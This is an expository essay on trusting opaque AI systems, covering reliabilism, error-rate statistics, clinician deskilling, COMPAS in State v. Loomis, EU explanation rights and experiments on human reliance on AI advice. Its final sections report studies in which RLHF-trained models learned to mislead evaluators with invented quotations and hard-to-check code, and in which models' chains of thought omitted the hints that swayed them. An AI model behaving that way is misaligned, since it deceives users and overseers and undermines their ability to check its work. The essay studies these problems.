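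Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked properly. About 37 seconds after launch, the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. A medical example is NarxCare, a program that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse. It flagged a woman named Kathryn as someone who might be collecting drugs from many sources, because her pets' prescriptions were under her name.

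A grave error matters for two reasons. The first is the harm it does. A program that makes one fatal mistake in 1,000 cases may be worse to use than one that makes ten harmless mistakes, although it is right more often. A reliabilist can easily accept this and count harm as well as errors. The second reason is that a bizarre mistake is evidence about cases nobody has seen yet. After Kathryn's case, people had grounds to expect the same error for every patient with a sick dog, and perhaps to suspect other confusions about whose prescriptions were whose. This is the more serious problem for reliabilism, because the overall success rate does not reflect this evidence.

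Durán has four replies. First, when a program makes an error, people should run it again under similar conditions. If the error does not come back, it was probably bad luck, such as a passing hardware fault, and the program may still be reliable. This test will excuse few mistakes by medical programs, because a trained network normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same scan.

Secondly, Durán says reliability is conditional. If a program recognises faces well but fails on people wearing surgical masks, users should suspend their trust in it while masks are common. Thirdly, if a better indicator of reliability becomes available, people have to adopt it, even if it shows that their confidence was misplaced. Anyone who relied on facial measurements to identify criminals should change their mind once they learn what criminologists know about the causes of crime. Finally, where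 people did not know an indicator was missing, debate among those affected can take precedence over the other indicators. Kathryn's doctors, for instance, could have compared the score with her medical history. Durán describes this as a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge. He concedes the four replies probably do not cover every case, but thinks Humphreys comes close to demanding a guarantee that no theory could offer.

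That seems a fair reply to Humphreys, since doctors also make terrible mistakes and nobody concludes that all doctors are unreliable. But the replies mostly cover what to do once someone has noticed an error or a change in conditions. In the pneumonia project, people noticed the asthma pattern only because another model happened to be readable. For errors nobody has noticed, users of an opaque program have to rely on how much it has been tested.

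A more recent exchange concerns the same issue. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, grants that some kinds of trust may require an explanation, but argues that those are not the kinds people should have towards AI. Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that opaque systems are not proper objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, sides with Baron. In Robertson's summary, Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have "a sound inductive basis". Much then depends on how many past cases make a sound basis, which statistics can partly answer.

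### How many cases are enough

Suppose that a program has a probability p of making a grave error on each patient, and that the cases are independent. The chance that it makes none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record of that length would be surprising. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the record, by the usual 5 per cent standard, one solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

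p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 cases without a grave error, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of grave errors is about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a grave error, or about 47,000 if one occurs.

Medical programs rarely get that much testing. Caruana and colleagues tested their pneumonia model on 4,352 patients. Even if someone had checked every prediction and found none dangerous, the bound would have been about 1 in 1,450. The bound also applies only to the average error rate across all patients. If 1 per cent of patients are pregnant, 30,000 cases include about 300 pregnant women, so the error rate for them could still be as high as 1 in 100.

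Someone also has to be able to recognise an error. The asthma predictions were correct according to the hospital's records, so checking them against those records would not have identified any as mistakes, however many patients were included. The cases have to be independent too. Ten scans each from 3,000 women provide less evidence than one scan each from 30,000, because a program that misreads one of a woman's scans will probably misread the others.

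The bound no longer holds if the patients change. Suppose that a program always fails on patients with some rare feature, which 1 in 100,000 people at one hospital have. There is a 74 per cent chance that none of these people will be among 30,000 test cases, so the program will probably make no errors in the test. If 1 in 100 patients at a second hospital have the feature, the program will fail there 100 times as often as the bound allows, because the bound was calculated correctly but only for the first hospital. KataGo's users had much the same problem when an opponent started building rings.

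Conditions can also change within one hospital. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that has correctly learned to rate severe cancer as more likely when a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program keeps applying the old rule, and some patients may have operations they don't need. Véliz and colleagues also contrast AI with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many programs change as they receive new data. Strictly speaking, each new version has no track record (n = 0) unless somebody can give a reason to think the update didn't affect its reliability. For an opaque program, that reason usually has to come from more testing.

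### Whether doctors keep the skill to check

Hospitals deal with the remaining uncertainty mainly by keeping a doctor involved. Durán and Jongsma say physicians should at least be able to judge whether a program's output is reasonable, and should watch for a decline in their own skills. The doctor is often the only check that does not depend on the program. If doctors look less carefully when a program helps them, that check gets weaker as people come to rely on it.

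A Polish study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors can lose skill quickly after they start using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres began using AI near the end of 2021 to point out possible growths during the procedure. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with it and some without. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

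Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

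But the study was observational. It compared different patients at different times and had no comparison group of centres that never used AI. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies in total, so doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, below the rate before the program was introduced. Since such programs usually raise detection, this suggests something else had changed, perhaps the workload or the mix of patients. The study is a good reason to investigate whether doctors lose skill, but it is far from proof that they do.

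The study also does not show whether the doctors lost skill or just became less attentive. Three months seems a short time to forget something learned over 2,000 procedures. The doctors may have got used to the program searching the screen for them, and then searched less thoroughly on days when it was off. If so, regular practice without the program might be enough to fix the problem. Doctors who train with AI from the start could have a worse problem, because they might never acquire the skill.

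Either possibility would affect how long a result like MASAI's stays valid. The trial's radiologists had mostly learned to read mammograms before such programs were common, and it measured how well they and the program did together. If the next generation reads less well, screening could miss more cancers even though neither the program nor the patients had changed. Hospitals could test for this by randomly choosing which centres get a program first and having doctors at all of them work without it on a few days each month.

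## Credit scores and criminal sentences

Nothing that happens after a prison sentence is imposed will show whether it should have been four years or six, whereas a hospital can wait two years and see which women developed cancer. Preventing further crime is only one purpose of a sentence, and judges must also follow rules about what they may consider and what they must explain. Lenders must follow similar but looser rules. If the law requires reasons, a program with an excellent record of predictions could still fail to produce a correct decision.

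### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, Judge Scott Horne received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff manage offenders. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to give separate scores, from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

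Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's criminal history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all his objections to COMPAS but restricted how judges may use it.

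Loomis had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he argued that he could not check the scores because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The court replied that he could see the scores and the list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as the number of times the police had arrested him (12). He could dispute any of these. But he could not see how COMPAS turned the answers into scores. If it gave far too much weight to an early arrest, a score could be too high even if all 21 answers were accurate, and Loomis would have had no way to find out.

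Evidence about the program's accuracy was mixed. A New York study found it 71 per cent accurate. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study found that its scale for general reoffending met the usual standard and its scale for violent reoffending did not. Nobody had finished testing it on people in Wisconsin. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. If that is right, judges were accepting the program's secrecy without getting more accurate predictions.

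Loomis also objected that COMPAS describes groups, whereas a judge has to sentence an individual. According to the corrections department's own guidance, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court accepted this as long as the judge weighs the score together with facts about the particular defendant.

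His remaining objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared each person with others of the same gender. The court accepted the use of gender either way, because men reoffend more often and ignoring this would make the scores less accurate for everyone. In 1976, however, the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, although the state had supported it with statistics about young men's drinking. That ruling was based on the right to equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked.

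Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score when they think about diverting a low-risk offender from prison, supervising someone in the community, or setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. They must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score has to list these limits and warn the judge that:

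- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, has not been validated for Wisconsin, and needs constant monitoring as populations change;
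- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply. Diverting someone from prison and deciding whether to imprison them are the same choice, yet the score may inform the first and not the second. The requirement that other factors independently support the sentence is also puzzling. The score adds nothing if those factors already settle the sentence, and it comes close to deciding the sentence if they leave several options open and the judge uses it to choose. Horne avoided the problem by saying afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Both points depend on what influenced the judge, which nobody else could check and which Horne himself may not have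 known for certain.

Abrahamson was troubled that the court did not understand the program it was ruling on. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief. She wanted sentencing judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of such a tool on the record.

In Wisconsin, a criminal sentence is correct only if the judge gives reasons for it. A judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning has misused the court's discretion, and an appeal court can overturn the sentence even if a careful judge would have chosen the same number of years. A program that produced only a number of years could not meet this standard, however good its predictions. The ruling protects the standard by requiring reasons that would support the sentence without the score, but it does not require anyone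 to understand the score.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know why. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. This duty applied to the scoring company even though the phone company had made the refusal. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's highest court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it.

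Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this information was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had already met its obligation. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what exactly the company had to tell her.

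In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly exercise their rights to give their view of it and contest it. The company therefore has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that CK can tell which of her personal data it used. It may not refuse on the grounds that the calculation is too complicated to explain.

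Handing over the formula would not satisfy this. Neither would a detailed description of every step, because most people could not use either to contest anything. Suppose that a company accepts customers who score at least 560, where

score = 500 + 40√a − 30m,

a is the number of years at the current address and m is the number of missed payments. A customer who has missed no payments and moved a year ago scores 540. Few people would see from the formula what they needed to know, which is that they would have been accepted after two years and three months at the same address. A real formula may have hundreds of terms. The CJEU suggests that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

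The Vienna judges had also asked how CK could know whether an explanation was true. Their expert wanted her to receive the formula, her own values and a list of scores from the six months on either side of hers. The CJEU ruled instead that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the protected material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. It therefore found that an Austrian rule was incompatible with EU law because it normally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. In Wisconsin, by contrast, no court had seen how COMPAS weighed its factors.

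The two cases also differ in how a failure to explain affects the decision. A Wisconsin sentence given without reasons is defective. Dun & Bradstreet broke the law by failing to explain CK's score, but that alone does not show that the score was wrong or that she should have had the contract, and she needed the explanation to find out.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes further duties for uses that it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring and helping courts apply the law. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. They could do all this without knowing why the system had rated one applicant higher than another.

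Article 86 lets people demand an explanation of a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, if it was made using a high-risk system's output and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever made the decision must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR provides one for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most where a human makes the final decision with a program's help, as Horne did.

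In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties in sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. Those sections include Article 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this account it kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems was also postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

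### What moved the decider and what makes the decision right

Someone who asks for the reasons behind a decision may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation gives *motivating reasons*, which are what moved the person who decided. A justification gives *normative reasons*, which are considerations that count in favour of the decision, whether or not they moved anybody. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of a man who thinks he may have an infection and donates blood to get tested for it, because that is less trouble than seeing his doctor. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting patients at risk.

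Babic and colleagues argue that people who demand explanations of opaque programs are asking for the wrong thing. The usual tools cannot supply motivating reasons. One of them, LIME, takes a single refused applicant, builds a simple model that agrees with the opaque one for very similar cases, and reports what mattered in the simple model. The simple model for the next applicant may be quite different. Even a perfect explanation would not be enough to justify trust, because a rule can be transparent and unfair. If a hospital openly gave people with red sports cars a worse chance of a kidney, nobody should trust that rule, even though it would be easy to understand.

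They judge the use of a model by whether someone can give an acceptable ethical justification for how it distributes benefits and harms. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They compare this to an appeal court, which assesses the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without trying to discover the judge's real motives. They want humans to work out the justification because they doubt that a machine should choose between moral principles. It would be silly to justify each prediction in computerised share trading, but a patient refused scarce treatment may have a right to a justification. Requiring one can restrain the powerful, make a society reflect on its rules, and show respect to the person who lost out.

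Their argument is persuasive about medical treatments and about rules that are plainly unfair. It is less persuasive when the correctness of a decision depends partly on what the decider took into account. Babic and colleagues grant that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. Wisconsin law also forbids judges to base a sentence on race or gender, and a defendant who can prove that a judge did so has grounds for appeal, even if other reasons could have justified the sentence.

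In one example from Babic and colleagues, a program ranks 100 patients for kidneys and puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young black patients in good health. They find this hard to justify, though they consider whether the ranking might be defensible if a fair lottery had produced it. They leave open how much weight the process should have, but if it matters at all, somebody needs to know what the process was.

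The opposing view is that lenders and courts owe people reasons they can assess and contest. Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, bases a version of this view on virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express and develop. Khalili argues that opaque programs work most smoothly for users who do not ask why, and that people who stop asking why about decisions that shape their lives lose some of their ability to notice what is morally important. Khalili wants people to avoid such programs for decisions like hiring, where applicants need to know the criteria to judge whether the process is fair. A plain account of what using the program means for their lives would be enough, and applicants would not need to follow the computation.

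Khalili's argument is mainly about what happens to people who use opaque programs, and it depends on an unproven claim about character. A user could care a great deal about reasons and still accept a well-tested program's answer. A stronger argument starts from the person affected, who often knows things that the decider does not. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cites an earlier ruling that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a mistaken report or fill its gaps. Someone who learns that a lender counted three missed payments can reply that two of them belonged to a former tenant. If the lender gives no reasons, it loses this check on its own mistakes. (Whether explanations also help people notice bad advice is a matter for experiment.)

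### An accurate refusal on a forbidden ground

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex. Suppose that a lender's opaque model does so anyway, and that the lender refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10 per cent. Two men, Martin and Oskar, apply. The true default rates for people with the same finances as theirs are:

| | Men | Women | Both, in equal numbers |
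| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same finances as Martin | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Same finances as Oskar | 16% | 12% | 14% |

The model puts Martin's risk of default at 12 per cent, and the lender refuses him. The prediction is right, since 120 out of every 1,000 men like him default, but the refusal is wrong because the decision also had to follow the law. A lender that ignored sex, as the law requires, would have put his risk at 9 per cent and accepted him.

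The model's track record would not show this. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have Martin's finances. A lender that ignores sex lends to all of them, and 180 of the 2,000, or 9 per cent, default. A lender that uses this model lends only to the women, and 6 per cent default. The unlawful model produces a lower default rate, which is the measure lenders usually watch, so more testing of the same kind would only strengthen the case for using it.

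Martin probably could not have found out either. Suppose the lender tells him that he would have been accepted if he had owed €2,000 less. This may be true, and the CJEU thought such information could be enough. But the lender does not tell him that a woman with the same debts would also have been accepted. When several changes would each have reversed a decision, a lender can choose to mention the one that causes it the least trouble. A right to reasons would not have protected Martin unless someone could compare the reasons with the model.

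Anyone with access to the model could have discovered the problem by running Martin's application again with only the sex changed. The predicted risk would drop from 12 to 6 per cent and the refusal would become an acceptance. This test avoids the weakness that Babic and colleagues find in LIME because it uses the real model, not a simplified copy. The tester doesn't need to understand how the model works, so a regulator who knows the law and can query the model can know that the refusal was wrong, even though neither Martin nor the model's designers could say how it weighs his data.

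This partly supports Babic and colleagues, because nobody had to examine the model's inner workings. But the regulator did need to know one fact about how the lender reached the decision, which was that sex made a difference. Babic and colleagues themselves suggest that a society may want to keep race and religion out of a decision whatever the consequences. Nobody can justify a model on that basis without finding out whether race or religion affected its decisions.

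Oskar's case is harder. His score is 16 per cent, and a lawful model would give him 14, so the lender would have refused him either way. The refusal has a good normative reason behind it, and someone who looked only at justifications would call it correct. But if the law forbids any use of an applicant's sex, the lender reached an acceptable result in a forbidden way. Oskar seems to have a claim to a fresh decision, though not to the loan. Loomis similarly argued that other grounds for his sentence did not cure the error of considering the score. In one respect, a program is easier to hold to account than a judge. The lender can build a model that leaves out sex and check whether Oskar would still be refused, but Horne could not sentence Loomis again without having seen the COMPAS report.

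Deleting sex from the data may not solve the problem. A model with thousands of inputs could infer most applicants' sex from what they buy, and then there would be no single entry to change. Someone with records of the applicants' sex could still check whether the model refuses men more often than women with the same finances. If it does, the lender might reply that spending habits are fair evidence of whether a person will repay, and a court would have to decide whether that is true or an excuse. A regulator can show that an opaque model uses a forbidden ground by finding one clear example, but to show that it uses none, someone would have to rule out every combination of inputs that might stand in for one. Ruling these out is much easier with a short, readable model like the four-fact one that matched COMPAS, so a lender that may have to prove its refusals lawful has good reason to use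 such a model, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

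## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

A right to reasons mainly helps people contest decisions already made. Doctors, lenders and judges who use a program need help earlier, when deciding whether to follow its advice. Many researchers hoped explanations would help, because someone who cannot check an answer might still notice that the reasons for it make no sense. Experimenters have tested this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without explanations.

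### Appropriate reliance

The usual goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An overall accuracy score can hide a failure to achieve this. For example, suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time. Because each question has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

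| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 25 points | 15 points |
| Questions answered correctly | 68 + 8 = 76 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

With explanations, people's accuracy rises from 76 to 80 per cent. The adviser alone also scores 80 per cent, so people could do just as well by accepting all its advice unread. Without explanations, they overrule the adviser 20 times and are wrong 12 times, so they get four fewer questions right than the adviser does. With explanations, they improve by overruling it less often. They do so only eight times, four of them wrongly, and match the adviser's score.

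The improvement also depends on how often the adviser is right. Explanations here make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and 20 points more likely to accept wrong advice, so they raise accuracy only if more than two-thirds of the advice is right. If half the advice were right, explanations would lower accuracy from 62.5 to 57.5 per cent.

The gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice has to shrink as both rates approach 100 per cent, so the narrower gap does not quite prove that people have become worse judges. In a standard model of such choices, people accept advice when it seems sound enough to pass some threshold. How sound the advice seems follows one bell curve for right advice and another of equal width, with a lower average, for wrong advice. On this model, the two averages are about 0.8 standard deviations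 apart both with and without explanations, so the explanations have lowered people's threshold and left their ability to tell right advice from wrong almost unchanged.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose a program gives the same advice about two loan applicants with identical files, and one of them later defaults. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge whether people relied on whichever party, human or program, could be expected to do better. A Go player should use this rule for a single move. Across many decisions, however, the rates at which people accept good and bad advice remain useful, because they show whether an explanation helped people tell the two apart.

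### Highlighted words and written arguments

By 2020 many studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the programs in these studies were usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the program's help, while the program alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such a program will raise their score, whether or not they understand it.

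Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and programs were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, and after screening each condition had about 100 participants. Some participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with advice from a program that judged 84 per cent of them correctly. Others answered 20 logic questions from the entrance exam for American law schools, on which the program scored 65 per cent and people alone about 67. Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the program was. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants earned more for each correct answer, and those who judged reviews could also earn a bonus, but not by just copying the program.

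On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. This rose to 89 per cent when they saw the program's advice and its confidence level, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights explaining the advice. People and program together did better than either alone, but the explanations made no detectable difference. The same was true of the other two tasks.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, much as in the invented example, explaining the program's choice made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The averages did not show this effect. But on the book reviews, explanations helped when the program was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most of its mistakes on books were obvious to people, who then learned to trust it less.

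One of the researchers, not a program, prepared the written arguments for the logic questions, adapting those for right answers from an exam-preparation book and writing those for wrong answers in the same style. People therefore had trouble with wrong advice even when a competent human had written the explanation. Bansal and colleagues also added the case for the program's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the program less often in those cases, but their final answers did not become significantly more accurate. Each question had four options, so a person who doubted the program's answer still had three others to choose from.

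Later research on many other tasks found similar results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

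Vaccaro and colleagues found that, over all the experiments, combining people with an AI improved performance when the human was the better of the two (g = 0.46) and reduced it when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and a program that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the program, so they would have done better to follow it every time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising which advice to reject.

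On average, whether the program explained itself made no significant difference, but the results varied enormously, so some explanations may have helped while others did harm. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) searched the same 74 papers for experiments that told people the right answer after each case, and found them in only ten. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the program did worse together than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95 per cent interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

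Someone who gets feedback can build a small track record of which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes. That would account for the pattern, but none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Feedback also isn't always enough to make explanations useful. Bansal and colleagues told people after each review whether they were right, and explanations still didn't help them more than the program's confidence score alone. In practice, feedback may come years late, as with a missed cancer, or never, as with a prison sentence.

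### Explanations that work like certificates

Fok and Weld, who both worked on Bansal's study, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Suppose a program reports that there is a way through a maze. People can believe it or solve the maze themselves. If the program also draws a path, they can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding a path. Fok and Weld compare the drawing to a certificate.

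The drawing can confirm only that an exit is reachable. If the drawn path crosses a wall, another path may still exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit proves very little. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would help. People could then compare the lengths, but they would still have to trust that no shorter path to any exit existed.

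In their contrasting example, a film review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A program wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighting may accurately show which words led the program to its answer, but a reader who looks only at those words will probably agree with the program. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which is the task the program was supposed to help with. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born and the program marks a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm.

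To support the theory, Fok and Weld list results for 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21, the explanation did not allow people to verify the answer, and people working with the program did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and the combination did better than either alone. In the other three, the explanation was of little use for verification, and the combination did better with or without it. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, and explanations differ in this only by degree.

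The theory also implies that for many important decisions no explanation will help much. For example, nobody can use a list of the factors behind a COMPAS score to verify that a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can give fluent reasons for almost any answer, but they can also cite sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Both results fit Fok and Weld's theory, because readers can look up a source and can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject.

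*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fewer than 1 per cent of people shown Google's AI summaries clicked a link to check them. It also cites an experiment in which apparent support for an answer raised people's trust even when the content of that support was random. An irrelevant citation may therefore persuade people as well as a relevant one if nobody opens it.

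### Training on human approval

The explanations so far have come from programs not trained to win approval, or from people not trying to. Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the model to get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, this training can make the model better at producing them.

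Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

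For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two versions of the reward, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences expressed by users of a public chatbot site. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programming, so they instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. Passing these tests predicted evaluators' verdicts almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's.

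| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the models' accuracy. In the first version of the reading task, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They were not making less effort, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

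The models' mistakes were harder to find after training. Before training, a model's argument for a wrong answer sometimes contradicted itself, or began by defending one option and finished by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and included invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. Faulty programs had fewer of the errors that people look for first. Their code was also more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and the programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the program written before training passed 58 per cent of the full set of tests and the one written after training passed only 27 per cent, but only the earlier program failed an evaluator's first test.

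Training a model on people's approval weakens the reasons a layperson normally has for trusting an argument. Consistency is some evidence that an argument is sound if an author who is wrong tends to slip up, but it is much weaker evidence when the model has been trained to produce arguments that people approve. Approval itself also becomes a worse check on whether an answer is correct, because the training favors answers that win approval, including wrong ones.

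When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models misled people far less often. That option requires ground truth, which is missing in just the cases where developers depend on human approval. The models were also much smaller than current ones, and the evaluators had little time. Experts with several days might have found more of the mistakes, though few people who use a chatbot spend several days on its answers. (Developers can also train models to give answers that are easier to check.)

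### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many language models now write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. This text looks like an explanation of how the model decided. It is *faithful* if it mentions what influenced the answer. The text could be unfaithful even if every sentence were true, just as a judge's written reasons might leave out the judge's dislike of the defendant.

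To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, experimenters ask it the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a clue that points to one option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the clue probably influenced it, and the experimenters check whether its reasoning mentions the clue.

Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When hints changed the answer, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. A reader of the reasoning would usually have seen an argument for the hinted option and no mention of the hint.

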